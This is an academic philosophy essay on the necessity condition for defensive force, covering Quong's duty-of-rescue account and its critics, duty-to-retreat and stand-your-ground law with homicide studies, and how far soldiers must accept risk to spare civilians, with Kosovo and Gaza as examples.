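These objections concern the source of Betty's obligation, and she could owe just as much if they all succeeded. Fabre considers using the ethics of rescue only as a guide to how much Betty must give up. If Betty would have to bear C to save Albert from some harm, perhaps she also has to bear C rather than inflict that harm on him. Fabre calls this approach promising but doubts that the same amount applies in both cases.

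### Whether a culpable attacker is owed less

Suppose that Betty would be morally required to bear cost C to pull Albert out of the lake. Now suppose that he is attacking her and she can stop him only by killing him. She can kill him at cost C to herself, or at slightly less than C by a method that is slightly more painful for him. Albert would be liable to the more painful death if it were her only option. Fabre takes Quong's view to imply that Betty must bear the full C, and finds that hard to accept when Albert is trying to murder her.

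As it stands, the case may not be a strong objection to Quong's view. At the lake, bearing C saves Albert's life. During the attack he dies either way, and bearing the last small part of C only spares him some pain. If the duty of rescue applies to the difference between two harms, as it does with the grenades, the only question is whether Betty must make a small extra sacrifice to prevent a small extra pain. A right to rescue from *serious* harm does not obviously require her to do so.

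Fabre supports her verdict with the case of a reckless swimmer. This time Albert has attacked nobody, but he went swimming in a stormy sea although Betty urged him not to. She can save him by sacrificing C, or save him in a way that hurts him a little more and requires her to sacrifice only C minus n. She would have to sacrifice C if there were no other way, but Fabre thinks she may choose the second rescue because of what he chose to do. If foolishness can reduce the sacrifice Betty owes him, a decision to attack someone surely can. A comparison with a blameless swimmer would help, perhaps someone swept off the beach by a freak wave. If Betty could choose the second rescue for him as well, Albert's recklessness would not explain the verdict.

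Still, many people think that rescuers owe less to those who are responsible for their own predicament, and Fabre says that Quong could readily accept this in its general form. He could then lower the limit on what defenders must sacrifice for culpable attackers and still compare Attack with Drowning, because Albert is equally to blame in both. But according to Joseph and Pummer, Quong denies that an attacker's right to rescue requires any less of other people. This fits his wider view that culpability does not determine how much defensive harm someone is liable to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of two muggers, one with no excuse and one acting under mild coercion, whose victims he thinks may use the same amount of force.

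One could agree about the muggers and still think the victim must run further to spare the man who was coerced. Quong's general view of culpability is also open to challenge. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, imagines that Albert hates Betty and diverts a trolley to kill her, ignoring strong evidence that this will save five people on the main track. In fact, the five were never in danger. Because Albert's evidence would have justified diverting the trolley even if Betty kept all her rights, Quong's theory implies that he is not liable to defensive harm. Christie reasonably treats this as a counterexample. It weakens the case for ruling out in advance that culpability affects how much a victim must give up to spare an attacker, though it doesn't show that culpability has this effect.

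Blameless attackers raise the same problem. Suppose that Albert reasonably mistakes Betty for her identical twin, Carla, who has threatened to kill him the next time she sees him. He attacks Betty, believing he is defending himself. Quong regards Albert as just as liable as a murderer. Fabre is inclined to say that Betty should sacrifice more to spare him than she would to spare a murderer, which seems right. But if the attacker's need alone determined how much Betty must sacrifice, she would have to sacrifice as much for the murderer as for Albert.

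So these objections do affect how much a defender must give up. The natural response would be a sliding scale, on which defenders owe less to murderers and more to people who attack by mistake. But Quong says the right cannot be forfeited because respecting it requires little sacrifice and brings a large benefit, and these seem to be equally good reasons for saying that it cannot shrink.

Lisa Hecht goes further in *Activating the Right to Be Rescued*. If people could trigger a right to rescue however they got into trouble, they would have arbitrary control over what others owed them, which Hecht thinks is incompatible with moral equality. She argues that people should have the right only if they were justified in doing what put them in peril. A murderer has no such justification, so the woman at the window would have no duty of rescue to jump for his sake. It seems Betty would also have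 no such duty to help Albert out of the lake, even if she would only get her sleeves wet. If that seems too harsh, it is a reason to doubt Hecht's condition.

Quong's replies to Hecht and others share their main title with his book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 2020 book for the version of necessity based on rescue, and cites Quong (2023), in *The Morality of Defensive Force*, for an alternative that grounds necessity in duties to bear burdens.

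### Leaving a party and staying at home

Fabre's remaining objection starts from two of Quong's cases. In *Two Options*, Albert begins a life-threatening attack on Betty at a party, and she can either go home or kill him. In *Dangerous Party*, Betty has not yet left for the party. She has reliable information that Albert will assault her if she goes and that she will then be able to survive by killing him, but she could stay at home instead.

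Quong thinks that Betty wrongs Albert if she kills him in Two Options, but not if she goes to the party in Dangerous Party and kills him when he attacks. He defends the second verdict by arguing that the opposite view would have the outrageous result that victims of domestic abuse wrong their abusers by killing them in self-defence whenever they could have avoided making them angry. But if leaving a party is a small enough sacrifice for Betty to owe it to Albert, staying at home can be just as small.

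Quong therefore needs something besides the size of the sacrifice to separate the cases, and he borrows it from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In Cohen's example, a kidnapper tells a child's parents that he will kill the child unless they pay, so whether the child dies is up to them. Perhaps they ought to pay, but the kidnapper has no standing to demand it, because he is the one making it true that the child will die if they don't. Quong calls this the interpersonal test. Albert fails it in Dangerous Party, where he cannot demand that Betty stay at home on the ground that he will otherwise attack her and force her to kill him.

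Fabre says that Albert fails it in Two Options too, since he could stop. Quong replies that the cases differ in timing. In Dangerous Party, at 6 p.m., Albert has not attacked anyone and is not liable to defensive force, so Betty has nothing to rescue him from yet. In Two Options he has already attacked by then, and he can ask her to use the gentlest means she can without unreasonable sacrifice. Fabre accepts the point about 6 p.m. but asks about 6.15, when Albert is still choosing to continue.

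Fabre illustrates this with a couple on a picnic. Albert dislikes the food, punches Betty, shouts that he will kill her and puts a knife to her throat. Betty can kill him, or knee him in the groin, run to the car and drive home. On Quong's view, Albert can claim that Betty owes it to him to flee, because fleeing would be only a modest sacrifice for her. Fabre thinks he can't claim this while he can still choose to stop. The test doesn't block his claim once he has fired a gun or released a poison, because he can no longer call off the attack.

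Quong could say that the precautions in Dangerous Party are more burdensome than they look. Missing one party is a small sacrifice, but a woman who had to avoid every place where a man might attack her would lose much of her freedom. This seems a promising way to explain the domestic abuse cases, but it would not distinguish missing one party from leaving one early. Fabre also reports that Quong concedes that some precautions Black Americans take to avoid police abuse, such as choosing which clothes to wear, are not especially onerous.

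Fabre concludes that Betty does not wrong Albert in either case, even if she could have walked out and gone home. Fabre admits that this seems to contradict every existing account of necessity, and it conflicts with the common judgement that a victim may not kill if she can leave through an unlocked door. The conflict is less sharp than it sounds, because Fabre leaves open whether Betty would be justified all things considered. But if Fabre is right, Betty owes nothing to a culpable attacker who could still stop, though there may be other reasons not to kill him.

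The interpersonal test works even less well for honest mistakes. If Betty goes to the party knowing that Albert will mistake her for Carla, and kills him when he attacks, Fabre thinks she wrongs him. The test as Quong states it implies that she does not, because Albert still has no actual justification for attacking.

### When the harsher option also saves someone else

Joseph and Pummer accept that Betty owes Albert the same in *Attack* as in *Drowning*, but deny that his right to rescue is the only right he has left. In *Conflict*, Albert is trying to kill you while Betty, who has no part in the attack, lies on a track in front of a trolley. You have two buttons.

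| | What Albert loses | What Betty loses | What happens to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild button | His left arm | Her right arm and both legs | You survive |
| Harsh button | Both arms and both legs | Nothing | You survive |
| Neither | Nothing | Her right arm and both legs | Albert kills you |

The mild button leaves Betty to lose three limbs, and the harsh one makes Albert lose three more than he had to. Pressing the harsh button seems plainly wrong, and Joseph and Pummer think it would still be wrong if it saved Betty from losing four limbs. We may not ordinarily inflict a serious injury on one person to spare another the same injury. It makes no difference that Albert's extra injuries are a side effect and not the means of saving Betty. But if Albert's only claim were to rescue, his claim and Betty's would be equally strong, and you could press either button, or perhaps you would have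 to toss a coin.

In *Conflict*, you lose the same amount whichever button you press, so the case counts against Quong's explanation but doesn't show that defenders must bear more. In *Attack (Extra Threat)*, described earlier, the choice of button does affect how much the defender loses. Betty can stop Albert by pressing a button that severs his finger, or one that severs his arm and also saves her legs from an unrelated trolley. If she only had to choose between rescuing her own legs and rescuing Albert's arm, she would be permitted to save her legs. Losing them is far more than a moderate cost, so on Quong's account she may press the button that severs his arm. Joseph and Pummer think that she may not destroy his arm as a side effect of saving her legs. If they are right, she must give up both legs to spare his arm, and the limit on what she must bear does not apply to this kind of loss.

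Quong might say that severing the arm is wrong because Albert is not liable to it, and that necessity is irrelevant. Joseph and Pummer reply that he cannot say this, because his theory implies that even a gratuitously harsh defence, if proportionate, wrongs the attacker only by violating his right to rescue.

He could instead accept that the harsh button is permissible in Conflict, on the ground that an attacker's claim to rescue counts for less when it competes with an innocent person's. But it would be odd if the attacker's claim counted for less against other people's claims but not against what the defender would have to give up. This reply also would not help him in Attack (Extra Threat), because no other person's claim is at stake there.

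A better reply is to narrow what attackers forfeit. Joseph and Pummer suggest that an attacker loses his rights only against harm that averts threats he is responsible for or intends. If Albert were also responsible for the danger to Betty in Conflict, you could press the harsh button. Quong could adopt this view and keep his limit on what a defender must sacrifice in ordinary cases such as Attack. He would have to give up the simple idea that the duty not to inflict unnecessary harm is just a duty of rescue, but that seems a small loss if the limit was what made the idea appealing.

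Joseph and Pummer's third objection is weaker. Some philosophers think we have stronger duties to rescue people who are physically near us. Suppose a distant man is trying to kill you while a boulder is about to crush two limbs of someone nearby. You can stop the attacker without harming him, or press a button that severs all four of the attacker's limbs and separately saves the person near you. If nearness strengthens duties of rescue, Quong's account could permit pressing the button, which seems absurd. But Quong can deny that nearness matters, and Joseph and Pummer do not claim that it does.

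The amendment would also matter in the case of the woman at the window if someone had put a bounty on her attacker. If the lost bounty counted as part of what she gives up to rescue him, a large enough bounty would make jumping a greater sacrifice than the limit requires, and she would be permitted to shoot him for the money. On the amended account she would not be, because the money does nothing to stop his attack.

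## The view that a victim need give up little or nothing to spare an attacker

Under Quong's limit, the woman at the window would still have to leave through an unlocked door to spare her attacker, and she might have to break her arm. Fabre thinks she would not wrong him by killing him even if she could have gone home instead. Uwe Steinhoff defends a rule under which she need not accept any extra danger to spare him.

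The case for asking so little of her starts from Fabre's point that the man can still stop. He would lose nothing he has a right to keep by putting the knife down. If somebody has to lose something, it seems fair that he should, because only he chose to put anything at stake. A rule that makes her bear the loss also gives him power over her, because each time he threatens her life, he can create a duty for her to leave the room or run a greater risk of dying.

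The obvious reply is that the attacker ought to put the knife down but won't, so the victim has to choose between her arm and his life. Someone who thinks she should jump can agree that this is unfair to her. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why that unfairness should matter more than a death.

### Steinhoff's criterion

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, separates whether a defender wrongs her attacker from whether her act is justified. Suppose Frank tries to kill you because he dislikes your nose. You could stop him just as easily with a Taser as with a revolver, but you shoot him in the chest. Steinhoff thinks that if the dying Frank complained that you could have been gentler, you could fairly answer, "Look who's talking." Someone who culpably attacks what other people have a right to keep has no complaint if he loses something no more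 important himself. Kant similarly held that a victim might owe moderation to humanity or to herself, but not to a murderous attacker.

Mary also attacks you, but only because someone has drugged her and she is hallucinating. If you shoot her when a Taser would do, Steinhoff thinks you do wrong her. Unlike Frank, she may be able to say truthfully that she would not have used needless force on you if your positions had been reversed.

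Steinhoff nevertheless thinks that shooting Frank is unjustified, because you can never be completely certain that your attacker is guilty like Frank and not innocent like Mary. Needless force adds nothing to your safety, so you have no good reason to run even a small risk of needlessly killing someone innocent. On this account, the necessity condition is a precaution for the sake of innocent people, and guilty attackers benefit from it only incidentally.

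*Retreating from Necessity*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, uses the case of the gunman at the cliff to raise a puzzle about retreat in general. Steinhoff's view suggests an answer. It seems that a culpable attacker may not fight back against a victim who could have retreated, because she has violated none of his rights.

The defender is innocent too, so the precautions required of her have to be fair to her. Steinhoff adapts a test from a commentary on the German penal code. The defender must choose the mildest means that promises a "safe, instant and conclusive defense", as a reasonable person in her situation would judge it. If no means promises that, she must choose the mildest one that promises the best available result. She may accept a greater risk to spare her attacker, but she doesn't have to.

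Lazar rejected a very similar rule because it would let a defender kill for an extra five percentage points of safety. Steinhoff accepts this implication. He imagines a defender who is practically certain to survive if she kills her attacker and has a 99 per cent chance if she uses a Taser. If defenders must use the Taser, one innocent person will die, on average, in every hundred such attacks. Lazar does not object to a defender killing as many culpable attackers as it takes to save her life. Steinhoff argues that if she may kill a hundred of them to escape certain death, she may also kill one to escape a one-in-a-hundred chance of death, since in both cases a hundred attackers die, on average, for each victim saved.

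The arithmetic is right, but it decides the question only if one adds the attackers' deaths together. Kamm compares the victim with one attacker at a time. On that comparison, each of the hundred attackers loses his life so that the victim can keep hers, whereas the lone attacker loses his so that she can avoid a 1 per cent risk. One can therefore consistently permit killing the hundred and forbid killing the lone attacker.

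Steinhoff also imagines the same man attacking her in this way every day. If she must always use the Taser, he suffers an occasional shock, while she has about a 63 per cent chance of dying within a hundred days. This looks like a powerful case for letting her kill him. But if she knows he will keep coming back, killing him also prevents the later attacks, so it gains her far more than one percentage point of safety.

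His sharpest point against Lazar is that a definition which leaves the weights open doesn't exclude the harsh rule.

The rule is harder to accept when the attacker is innocent. Steinhoff follows German law, under which a defender must retreat from an innocent attacker if she can, and may have to accept more serious losses than she would to spare a culpable one. But she need not accept any extra danger to her life or body. So she could kill Mary instead of stunning her if killing made her one percentage point safer. This is a strange result if the purpose of the necessity condition is to protect innocent people. Steinhoff says the precautions must balance the innocent defender's interests against those of other innocent people, but this rule doesn't seem to do that, because it lets the smallest risk to her outweigh Mary's life.

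German law imposes no duty to retreat from a culpable attacker, so on Steinhoff's view the woman could apparently shoot a murderer even if she could leave unharmed through the unlocked door. Yet the reason for choosing the Taser over the revolver seems to be an equally good reason for leaving. Using the Taser and leaving are both perfectly safe for her, and in either case the man might turn out to be drugged. To treat them differently, Steinhoff needs to show that leaving burdens her in some way that using the Taser does not.

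### Whether retreat costs a victim her honour

A victim who spares her attacker might give up her honour, which in this debate means her standing as a moral equal, not her reputation. Daniel Statman and Helen Frowe argue that an attacker threatens his victim's honour as well as her body, because he treats her as an object. Force she doesn't need to protect her body might then be necessary to defend her honour. Bowen's *Necessity and Liability* examines whether this could justify a victim in killing her attacker when she could have retreated without loss and called the police, who would have subdued him without harming him.

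The argument is most convincing when resistance cannot succeed. Suppose a woman cannot stop a man who is raping her, but she can break his wrist. It would be absurd to tell her that she may not do so because it won't stop him. On the honour account, the injury has a purpose, since it affirms the equal standing that he is denying. (Steinhoff reaches the same verdict without honour, because he thinks that resisting an attack is self-defence even when it cannot reduce the harm.)

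Frowe limits the argument by holding that the threat to a victim's honour is less grave than the physical threat, and so justifies less force, and that it lasts only as long as the physical threat. If it lasted longer, the woman might be permitted to break the man's wrist when she saw him in a bar the next day.

Bowen doubts that the first limit holds as a general rule, because a bigot who flicks someone's ear, thinking her race inferior, may damage her standing more than he hurts her physically. The second limit leads to a dilemma when the victim can retreat. If her honour is harmed only when the attack happens, she can prevent both the attack and the harm to her honour by leaving. If her attacker has already violated her honour by setting out to kill her, killing him can only restore it afterwards, and then the injury in the bar would seem permissible too.

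Someone who accepts the argument could reply that the retreat itself is humiliating, because the attacker has made the victim run. But that humiliation must still be bad enough to justify killing him. Bowen thinks it might justify breaking the attacker's leg. He supposes that someone would give up a month of life to avoid a broken leg. The harm of being killed now, minus the harm of a broken leg, is then about as bad as being killed a month from now, and that remaining harm is still unjustified. McMahan's method of turning necessity into proportionality supports the same conclusion, since few people think a woman may kill a man just to avoid the humiliation of walking out of a room.

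Bowen also asks why a victim must use violence to affirm her standing, and gives the example of Gandhi's followers, who protested peacefully despite British soldiers' brutality during the Salt March. Statman replies that violence is the conventional way to protect honour, and that someone like Gandhi has overcome his concern for honour. Bowen thinks we should reject this convention. Bowen's reply is a good answer to someone who would rather kill than leave, but a weaker one to the woman whose only option is to break the man's wrist.

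Liberty is a more promising reason for refusing to retreat. Steinhoff (2016), in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, argues that a victim may kill a kidnapper who would otherwise hold her for three years in decent conditions and then release her. If that is right, a woman who could escape a stalker only by hiding for three years could presumably refuse to hide, even if he would die as a result. Leaving a party early is a much smaller loss of liberty, so the argument supports letting her refuse long or repeated retreats, but not a rule that she never has to leave.

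### How the law sets the price

The traditional common-law rule requires a person to retreat before using deadly force if she can retreat safely. The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, requires retreat only if she knows that retreating would let her avoid using deadly force "with complete safety". She also doesn't have to retreat from her home or, usually, her workplace, unless she started the fight. The home exception is called the castle doctrine.

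Stand-your-ground laws extend that exception to public places where the defender has a right to be. Florida passed the first such statute in 2005. At least 35 states now have one or extend the castle doctrine beyond the home, according to a count by the research organisation RAND reported in Stateline's *Stand-your-ground laws linked to higher homicide rates, new report finds* (2025). The necessity condition still applies under these laws. A defender in Florida must reasonably believe that deadly force is necessary to prevent death, great bodily harm or a forcible felony such as robbery, but walking away no longer counts as an alternative.

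German lawyers sum up their rule on self-defence in the adage "Right need not yield to wrong". Steinhoff explains that a defender need not yield for the wrongdoer's benefit, but may have to for the sake of bystanders. Under this principle, courts in the Weimar Republic let an owner shoot at an apple thief if he had no other way to stop the theft. German law now forbids grossly disproportionate defence, and a defender must still use the mildest of equally effective means. If she uses too much force out of fear or confusion, the excess is unjustified, but she normally owes her attacker no compensation.

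| Rule | Must she leave a public place? | Must she leave her home? | Must she leave if it is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to retreat, with no exception for the home | Yes, if it is safe | Yes, if it is safe | No |
| Model Penal Code | Yes, if it is completely safe | No | No |
| Stand-your-ground laws | No | No | No |
| German law, against a culpable attacker | No | No | No |

None of these rules would require the woman to jump from the window, because a jump that breaks her arm is not a safe retreat. So on risk and injury, even the traditional duty to retreat is closer to Steinhoff's view than to Lazar's or Quong's. The rules disagree about whether a defender must leave through an unlocked door when she would lose only her liberty to stay and perhaps some dignity. None of them treats dignity as a separate consideration, so she may stay to avoid the humiliation of leaving only where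 the rule already lets her stay.

The rules for giving up property are different. Under the Model Penal Code, a person may not use deadly force if she knows she can avoid it by handing over an object to someone who claims a right to it. A robber makes no such claim, so his victim doesn't have to hand over her wallet to spare his life. German law goes further and lets an owner use force to protect the property itself, unless the force is grossly disproportionate.

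### What happened when American states removed the duty to retreat

Supporters of stand-your-ground laws expect them to deter criminals, who would have more reason to fear armed resistance. Critics expect more arguments to end in shootings.

Humphreys, Gasparrini and Wiebe's *Evaluating the impact of Florida's "Stand Your Ground" self-defense law on homicide* used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a break in a trend when a policy takes effect. It examined monthly deaths in Florida from 1999 to 2014 and found that homicides rose abruptly by 24.4 per cent and gun homicides by 31.6 per cent after the law took effect, and that both increases lasted. Central Florida Public Media (2017) reported that the researchers also compared Florida with four states that had no such law, and used gun suicides as a check. If guns had simply become more common, gun suicides would probably have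 risen too, but the suicide rate stayed steady.

This makes several other explanations less likely, but the researchers acknowledged that something specific to Florida could still have contributed. Humphreys said they could not tell whether more people had armed themselves or people had reacted more violently to threats.

The study also counted lawful and unlawful killings together. Some readers objected that if the extra deaths were justifiable homicides, the law might be working as intended. The three researchers addressed this objection in *Association between enactment of a “Stand Your Ground” self-defense law* and found that both kinds had increased. Justifiable homicides rose by 75 per cent, but they had been a small share of the total. The law had also changed which killings count as justifiable, so this figure doesn't show how many of them were morally justified.

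*Analysis of “Stand Your Ground” Self-defense Laws and Statewide Rates of Homicides* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 41 states, comparing 23 that passed these laws between 2000 and 2016 with 18 that did not. It used monthly deaths from 1999 to 2017. Homicides rose by 7.8 per cent and gun homicides by 8.0 per cent. A separate analysis of only the states that passed the laws found increases of 9.9 and 10.8 per cent. The estimates amount to 58 to 72 extra homicides a month. Suicides, again used as a check, did not change.

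Results varied widely around the national average. Increases ranged from 16.2 to 33.5 per cent in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Missouri, while Texas, Arizona, Michigan and several other states showed no significant change. No state had a significant fall, which counts against the claim that the laws save lives by deterring killers. It is less certain that the laws caused the increases. About three-quarters of the states that adopted them did so between October 2005 and September 2007, so another change at that time, especially in the South, could have produced part of the rise. Degli Esposti and colleagues mention lobbying campaigns and shifts in public attitudes as possible causes of both the laws and the deaths. Even so, *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws*, a later review, rated the study's methods highly.

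RAND (2026) has since published the final scheduled edition of its review of American gun policy, which covers 207 studies of 18 kinds of policy. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review finds "supportive" evidence, RAND's highest rating, that stand-your-ground laws increase gun homicides and homicides overall.

That rating is less decisive than it sounds. *Antis Again Attack 'Stand Your Ground' as 'Shoot First'* (Workman, 2025), an article in a gun-rights magazine, quotes an earlier RAND analysis. Seven of the eight better studies linked the laws to more gun homicides, but the increase was statistically significant in only three of them, and one of those three results applied just to urban areas. The only sound study of justifiable homicides had uncertain results. RAND also called the data on defensive gun use "extremely weak".

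That last gap matters most for the moral question. We can't tell from a homicide count whether the dead person was a would-be murderer or someone killed in a drunken argument, or whether the killer could have left safely. The count also leaves out anyone whom a bolder defence saved from rape or injury. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety cites research that found justifiable homicides rose by 55 per cent in states with these laws, and treats this as evidence of harm. Workman calls the same figure "the important line", presumably because he thinks it shows people defending themselves.

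Better data would not settle how much an attacker's life should count against his victim's freedom to stay where she is. Even if every extra death were that of a would-be murderer whose intended victim could have walked away, Fabre could still say that the victims had wronged nobody, while Lazar would count each death as harm that gave the victim no extra protection.

The findings are more of a problem for Steinhoff, whose necessity condition is meant to protect innocent people from mistakes. Philosophers stipulate that the victim is innocent and the attacker guilty, but real defenders are harder to classify. The Rockefeller Institute's *Stand-Your-Ground, the Castle Doctrine, and Public Safety* cites a study of Florida cases through 2014 in which nearly 60 per cent of those who claimed self-defence after a killing had previously been arrested. A past arrest doesn't show that someone was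 the aggressor this time, but the claim of self-defence is hard to check because the only other witness is often dead.

If people often misjudge such confrontations, a duty to leave when leaving is safe seems to be the sort of precaution that Steinhoff's reasoning supports. In his work on proportionality, he accepts that precautionary rules depend on the balance of interests in each society, so he could support a duty to retreat in a heavily armed one. He could also reply that each defender has to limit her own chance of killing someone innocent, not the number of homicides in her state. The state's figures would then matter only as evidence of how often people in her position misjudge the threat.

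## How much more must be borne to spare bystanders

Two men are about to murder a woman, and she can stop them in two ways. If she kills them both, she has a 99 per cent chance of surviving and will suffer a minor injury. The other way is certain to save her and harms neither man, but it will kill a bystander as a side effect. McMahan thinks she must kill the two men, because she may not take a bystander's life to gain one percentage point of safety and avoid a minor injury.

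Steinhoff thinks a defender may kill a culpable attacker, rather than use a Taser, to gain the same percentage point. The defender gains about as much in both cases, so the difference must be that the attacker, unlike the bystander, is liable to be killed.

McMahan would reach the same verdict if the defender stood to gain more than a single percentage point. He thinks killing the bystander would be disproportionate even if she had no other way to survive, because his death would not be substantially less bad than hers. On his view, she may have to give up her life to spare him. Philosophers who would let her save herself at the bystander's expense can still agree that she may not kill him for one percentage point. If her death counts as 100 units, she gains one unit and avoids a minor injury, while the bystander's death must count as at least 100.

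Harming a bystander can still be the better choice. If a victim can stop her would-be killer either by killing him or by painfully bruising a bystander, McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander.

### How many lives must be saved

Suppose soldiers with a just cause can save their fellow citizens only by killing some foreign civilians as a side effect. In his work on the conduct of war, McMahan shows how widely views could differ on how many civilians the soldiers may kill. Some philosophers think people may give their own lives some priority, and a few might allow a victim to kill two bystanders to save herself. If she could transfer this permission to the soldiers defending her, and if shared citizenship strengthened it, a soldier might be permitted to kill three foreign civilians to save one compatriot.

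McMahan rejects these assumptions. He thinks the reason not to kill an innocent person is stronger than the reason to save one, and that an unrelated third party clearly may not kill a bystander to save a single victim. He also thinks citizenship makes little difference. He finds it implausible that saving some number of compatriots would justify killing a foreign civilian if saving the same number of foreigners would not.

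He bases his own figure on the runaway trolley. Most people would divert it to save five people even though this would kill one, and he suspects that far fewer would do so to save three or four. Many people also think killing is harder to justify when it involves creating a new threat, as bombing does, rather than redirecting an existing one. So he suggests that their intuitions commit them to requiring six or more lives saved for each civilian killed. The permissive view lets a soldier kill at least fifteen times as many civilians for each life saved as the restrictive view does.

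Soldiers' own lives are harder to place on this scale. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces to stop their attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Its planes flew above 15,000 feet, out of range of anti-aircraft fire, and it sent no ground troops. McMahan (2010) explains in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that NATO's forces suffered no casualties, but their bombing was less accurate and killed more civilians than a riskier campaign would have. Some of the dead were the Albanians NATO had set out to protect.

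In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka proposes a rough way to weigh soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. Soldiers have given up their right not to be killed in war, which counts against favouring them, but their own country owes them special concern, which counts in their favour. Hurka suggests that these may roughly cancel out, so a country choosing whom to rescue could save n + 1 of its soldiers rather than n enemy civilians. But killing is worse than failing to save, so a tactic that kills n civilians must save "rather more than n + 1" soldiers.

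If flying high caused 100 extra civilian deaths, it would therefore have had to save well over 101 aircrew. The actual death toll isn't enough for this calculation, which also requires an estimate of what would have happened at a lower altitude. With numbers this large, the "+ 1" hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on how much "rather more" is, which Hurka doesn't specify. The starting point could also be different for conscripts. If soldiers' lives are discounted because they volunteered, conscripts' lives should be discounted less, and a country could then permissibly kill more civilians to protect them.

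McMahan doubts that saving soldiers always counts in this way. Suppose that saving five lives is just enough to justify killing one civilian. Soldiers can save 100 compatriots by killing 20 enemy civilians, but ten of the soldiers will then die unless they kill two more civilians. McMahan counts only the 100 as saved, because the soldiers were not in danger before they intervened. Killing 22 civilians would therefore exceed the limit, which it would not if the ten soldiers also counted, so the soldiers should go only if they are willing to lose ten of their own. But if an ambush they could not have foreseen puts the ten in danger halfway through, they may kill the two civilians, because the choice by then is between ten lives and two.

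### Whether a state may put its soldiers first

Israel's invasion of Gaza in 2008–09 made this question a public controversy. More than 1,000 Palestinians died, most of them civilians according to most observers, while Israel lost ten soldiers, four of them to friendly fire. Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli army's College of National Defense, and Major General Amos Yadlin had written two articles in 2005 on the ethics of fighting terrorism. Many Israelis believed the articles had influenced the campaign.

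Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, so the state needs a compelling reason to endanger his life. They hold that a state is responsible for everyone in territory it effectively controls, whatever their nationality. Without that control, it is not responsible for terrorists living and fighting among civilians, and it need not expose its soldiers to extra danger because of it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, they denied that this ranks soldiers above foreign civilians. They pointed to the more than 150,000 warning calls Israel made during the operation, and said an army can take on burdens for the sake of civilians without endangering its soldiers.

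Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer think an army sometimes has to put its soldiers at risk to spare bystanders. If soldiers come under fire from a rooftop, they should try to get close enough to find out who is inside rather than call in artillery that may destroy the building. Warnings are not enough, because some people are too old or ill to leave, or have nowhere to go. The army has to find out whether they have left, and that usually involves risk.

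Margalit and Walzer also object that no army controls the ground it is attacking, or it would not need to attack. Kasher and Yadlin would require great care if the militant group Hezbollah seized an Israeli kibbutz, so Margalit and Walzer argue that Kasher and Yadlin should require it everywhere. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) reply that an army has effective control if it is able to impose its will, even if that takes a battle.

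This might rescue the distinction, but it doesn't explain why control should affect what soldiers may do to other people. McMahan imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if bystanders get hurt. Her instruction can't give him a permission that an orphan would lack. He thinks a state's duty to its soldiers can't create permissions either. Otherwise Palestinian fighters could never have the same permission, however just their cause, because they have no state with a duty to protect them. And if defending a country would require a greater sacrifice than the state may demand of its own citizens, the state certainly may not impose that sacrifice on foreigners. Its only permissible option might then be defeat.

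The political scientist Shlomo Avineri objected that no democratic leader would take as much care to defend enemy civilians as the country's own. Margalit and Walzer agreed that a state owes its citizens much more protection than it owes foreigners, but said that it must protect civilians of any nationality from its own attacks. Their answer seems right, because Avineri's objection concerns whom to rescue, while the dispute is about whom an army may kill to keep its soldiers safe.

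Kasher and Yadlin have a more practical objection to Walzer's later proposal that soldiers accept "some risk". They argue that a large force needs uniform rules, and each commander would interpret those words differently. They would ask instead whether a risk is justified or excessive, and they consider the risk of searching for remaining civilians after thorough warnings excessive. But "excessive" is just as vague until someone says how many civilian deaths would justify how much danger. They are right that a soldier deserves to be told why he is being put at risk, and it is a good enough reason that he would otherwise kill people who threaten nobody.

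### Role, consent and who benefits

Margalit and Walzer hold that soldiers should bear the risk because they are trained to injure others, and because confining violence to soldiers limits war. McMahan agrees with their conclusion but rejects both reasons. He argues that people who use justified force can also injure others without becoming fair targets, and that if the aim were simply to limit violence, most victims of aggression should surrender.

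McMahan thinks the explanation is simpler: taking risks is a soldier's job. Suppose a gang is beating someone severely, and a rescuer can stop them without risk to himself by a method that injures the victim less badly than the beating would. Or he can spare the victim entirely by accepting a smaller injury himself. McMahan thinks a police officer should take the injury, but a passer-by may choose the method that is safe for him.

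It is easier to argue that soldiers must take risks to spare civilians if they chose to be soldiers than if the state conscripted them. A letter in The New York Review of Books argued that death is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for Israel's conscripts. Kasher and Yadlin go further, arguing that even volunteering does not justify every use of volunteers, just as it would not justify slavery. McMahan replies that people can have a duty to enlist when their country needs defending, and that fair conscription then gives them a soldier's duties without their consent. He accepts that someone unjustly forced to fight may not have those duties. That soldier still has a reason to spare civilians, because he would be killing them and not merely failing to save them.

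Special ties also matter, but mainly to what soldiers owe the people they defend. Soldiers have extra reason not to kill their own relatives, friends and fellow citizens, and are usually better able to face danger than those people are. McMahan denies that these ties permit soldiers to shift the danger onto foreigners.

McMahan does think that civilians may have to share the risk of an operation that protects them. Suppose a government has imprisoned 100 innocent people and will kill 50 of them at random. Soldiers can stop this in two ways, one of which would kill five of the prisoners and the other five neutral civilians. McMahan would choose the one that kills prisoners, because it still raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, whereas the neutral civilians have nothing to gain. He calls the prisoners *expected beneficiaries*, meaning that the operation lowers their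 overall risk of harm. The term does not cover people whom a war would only make richer.

This gave NATO some latitude in Kosovo, because many of the Albanians it endangered stood to gain from the intervention. McMahan thinks NATO's pilots could fairly have shifted some of the risk onto them, but not all of it, because of the pilots' professional duty and the constraint against killing. In Gaza the Palestinian civilians were bystanders, so he thinks Israel's conduct was harder to defend. He doesn't say how much risk beneficiaries must accept, so we can use the distinction to rank the two campaigns but not to derive another exchange rate.

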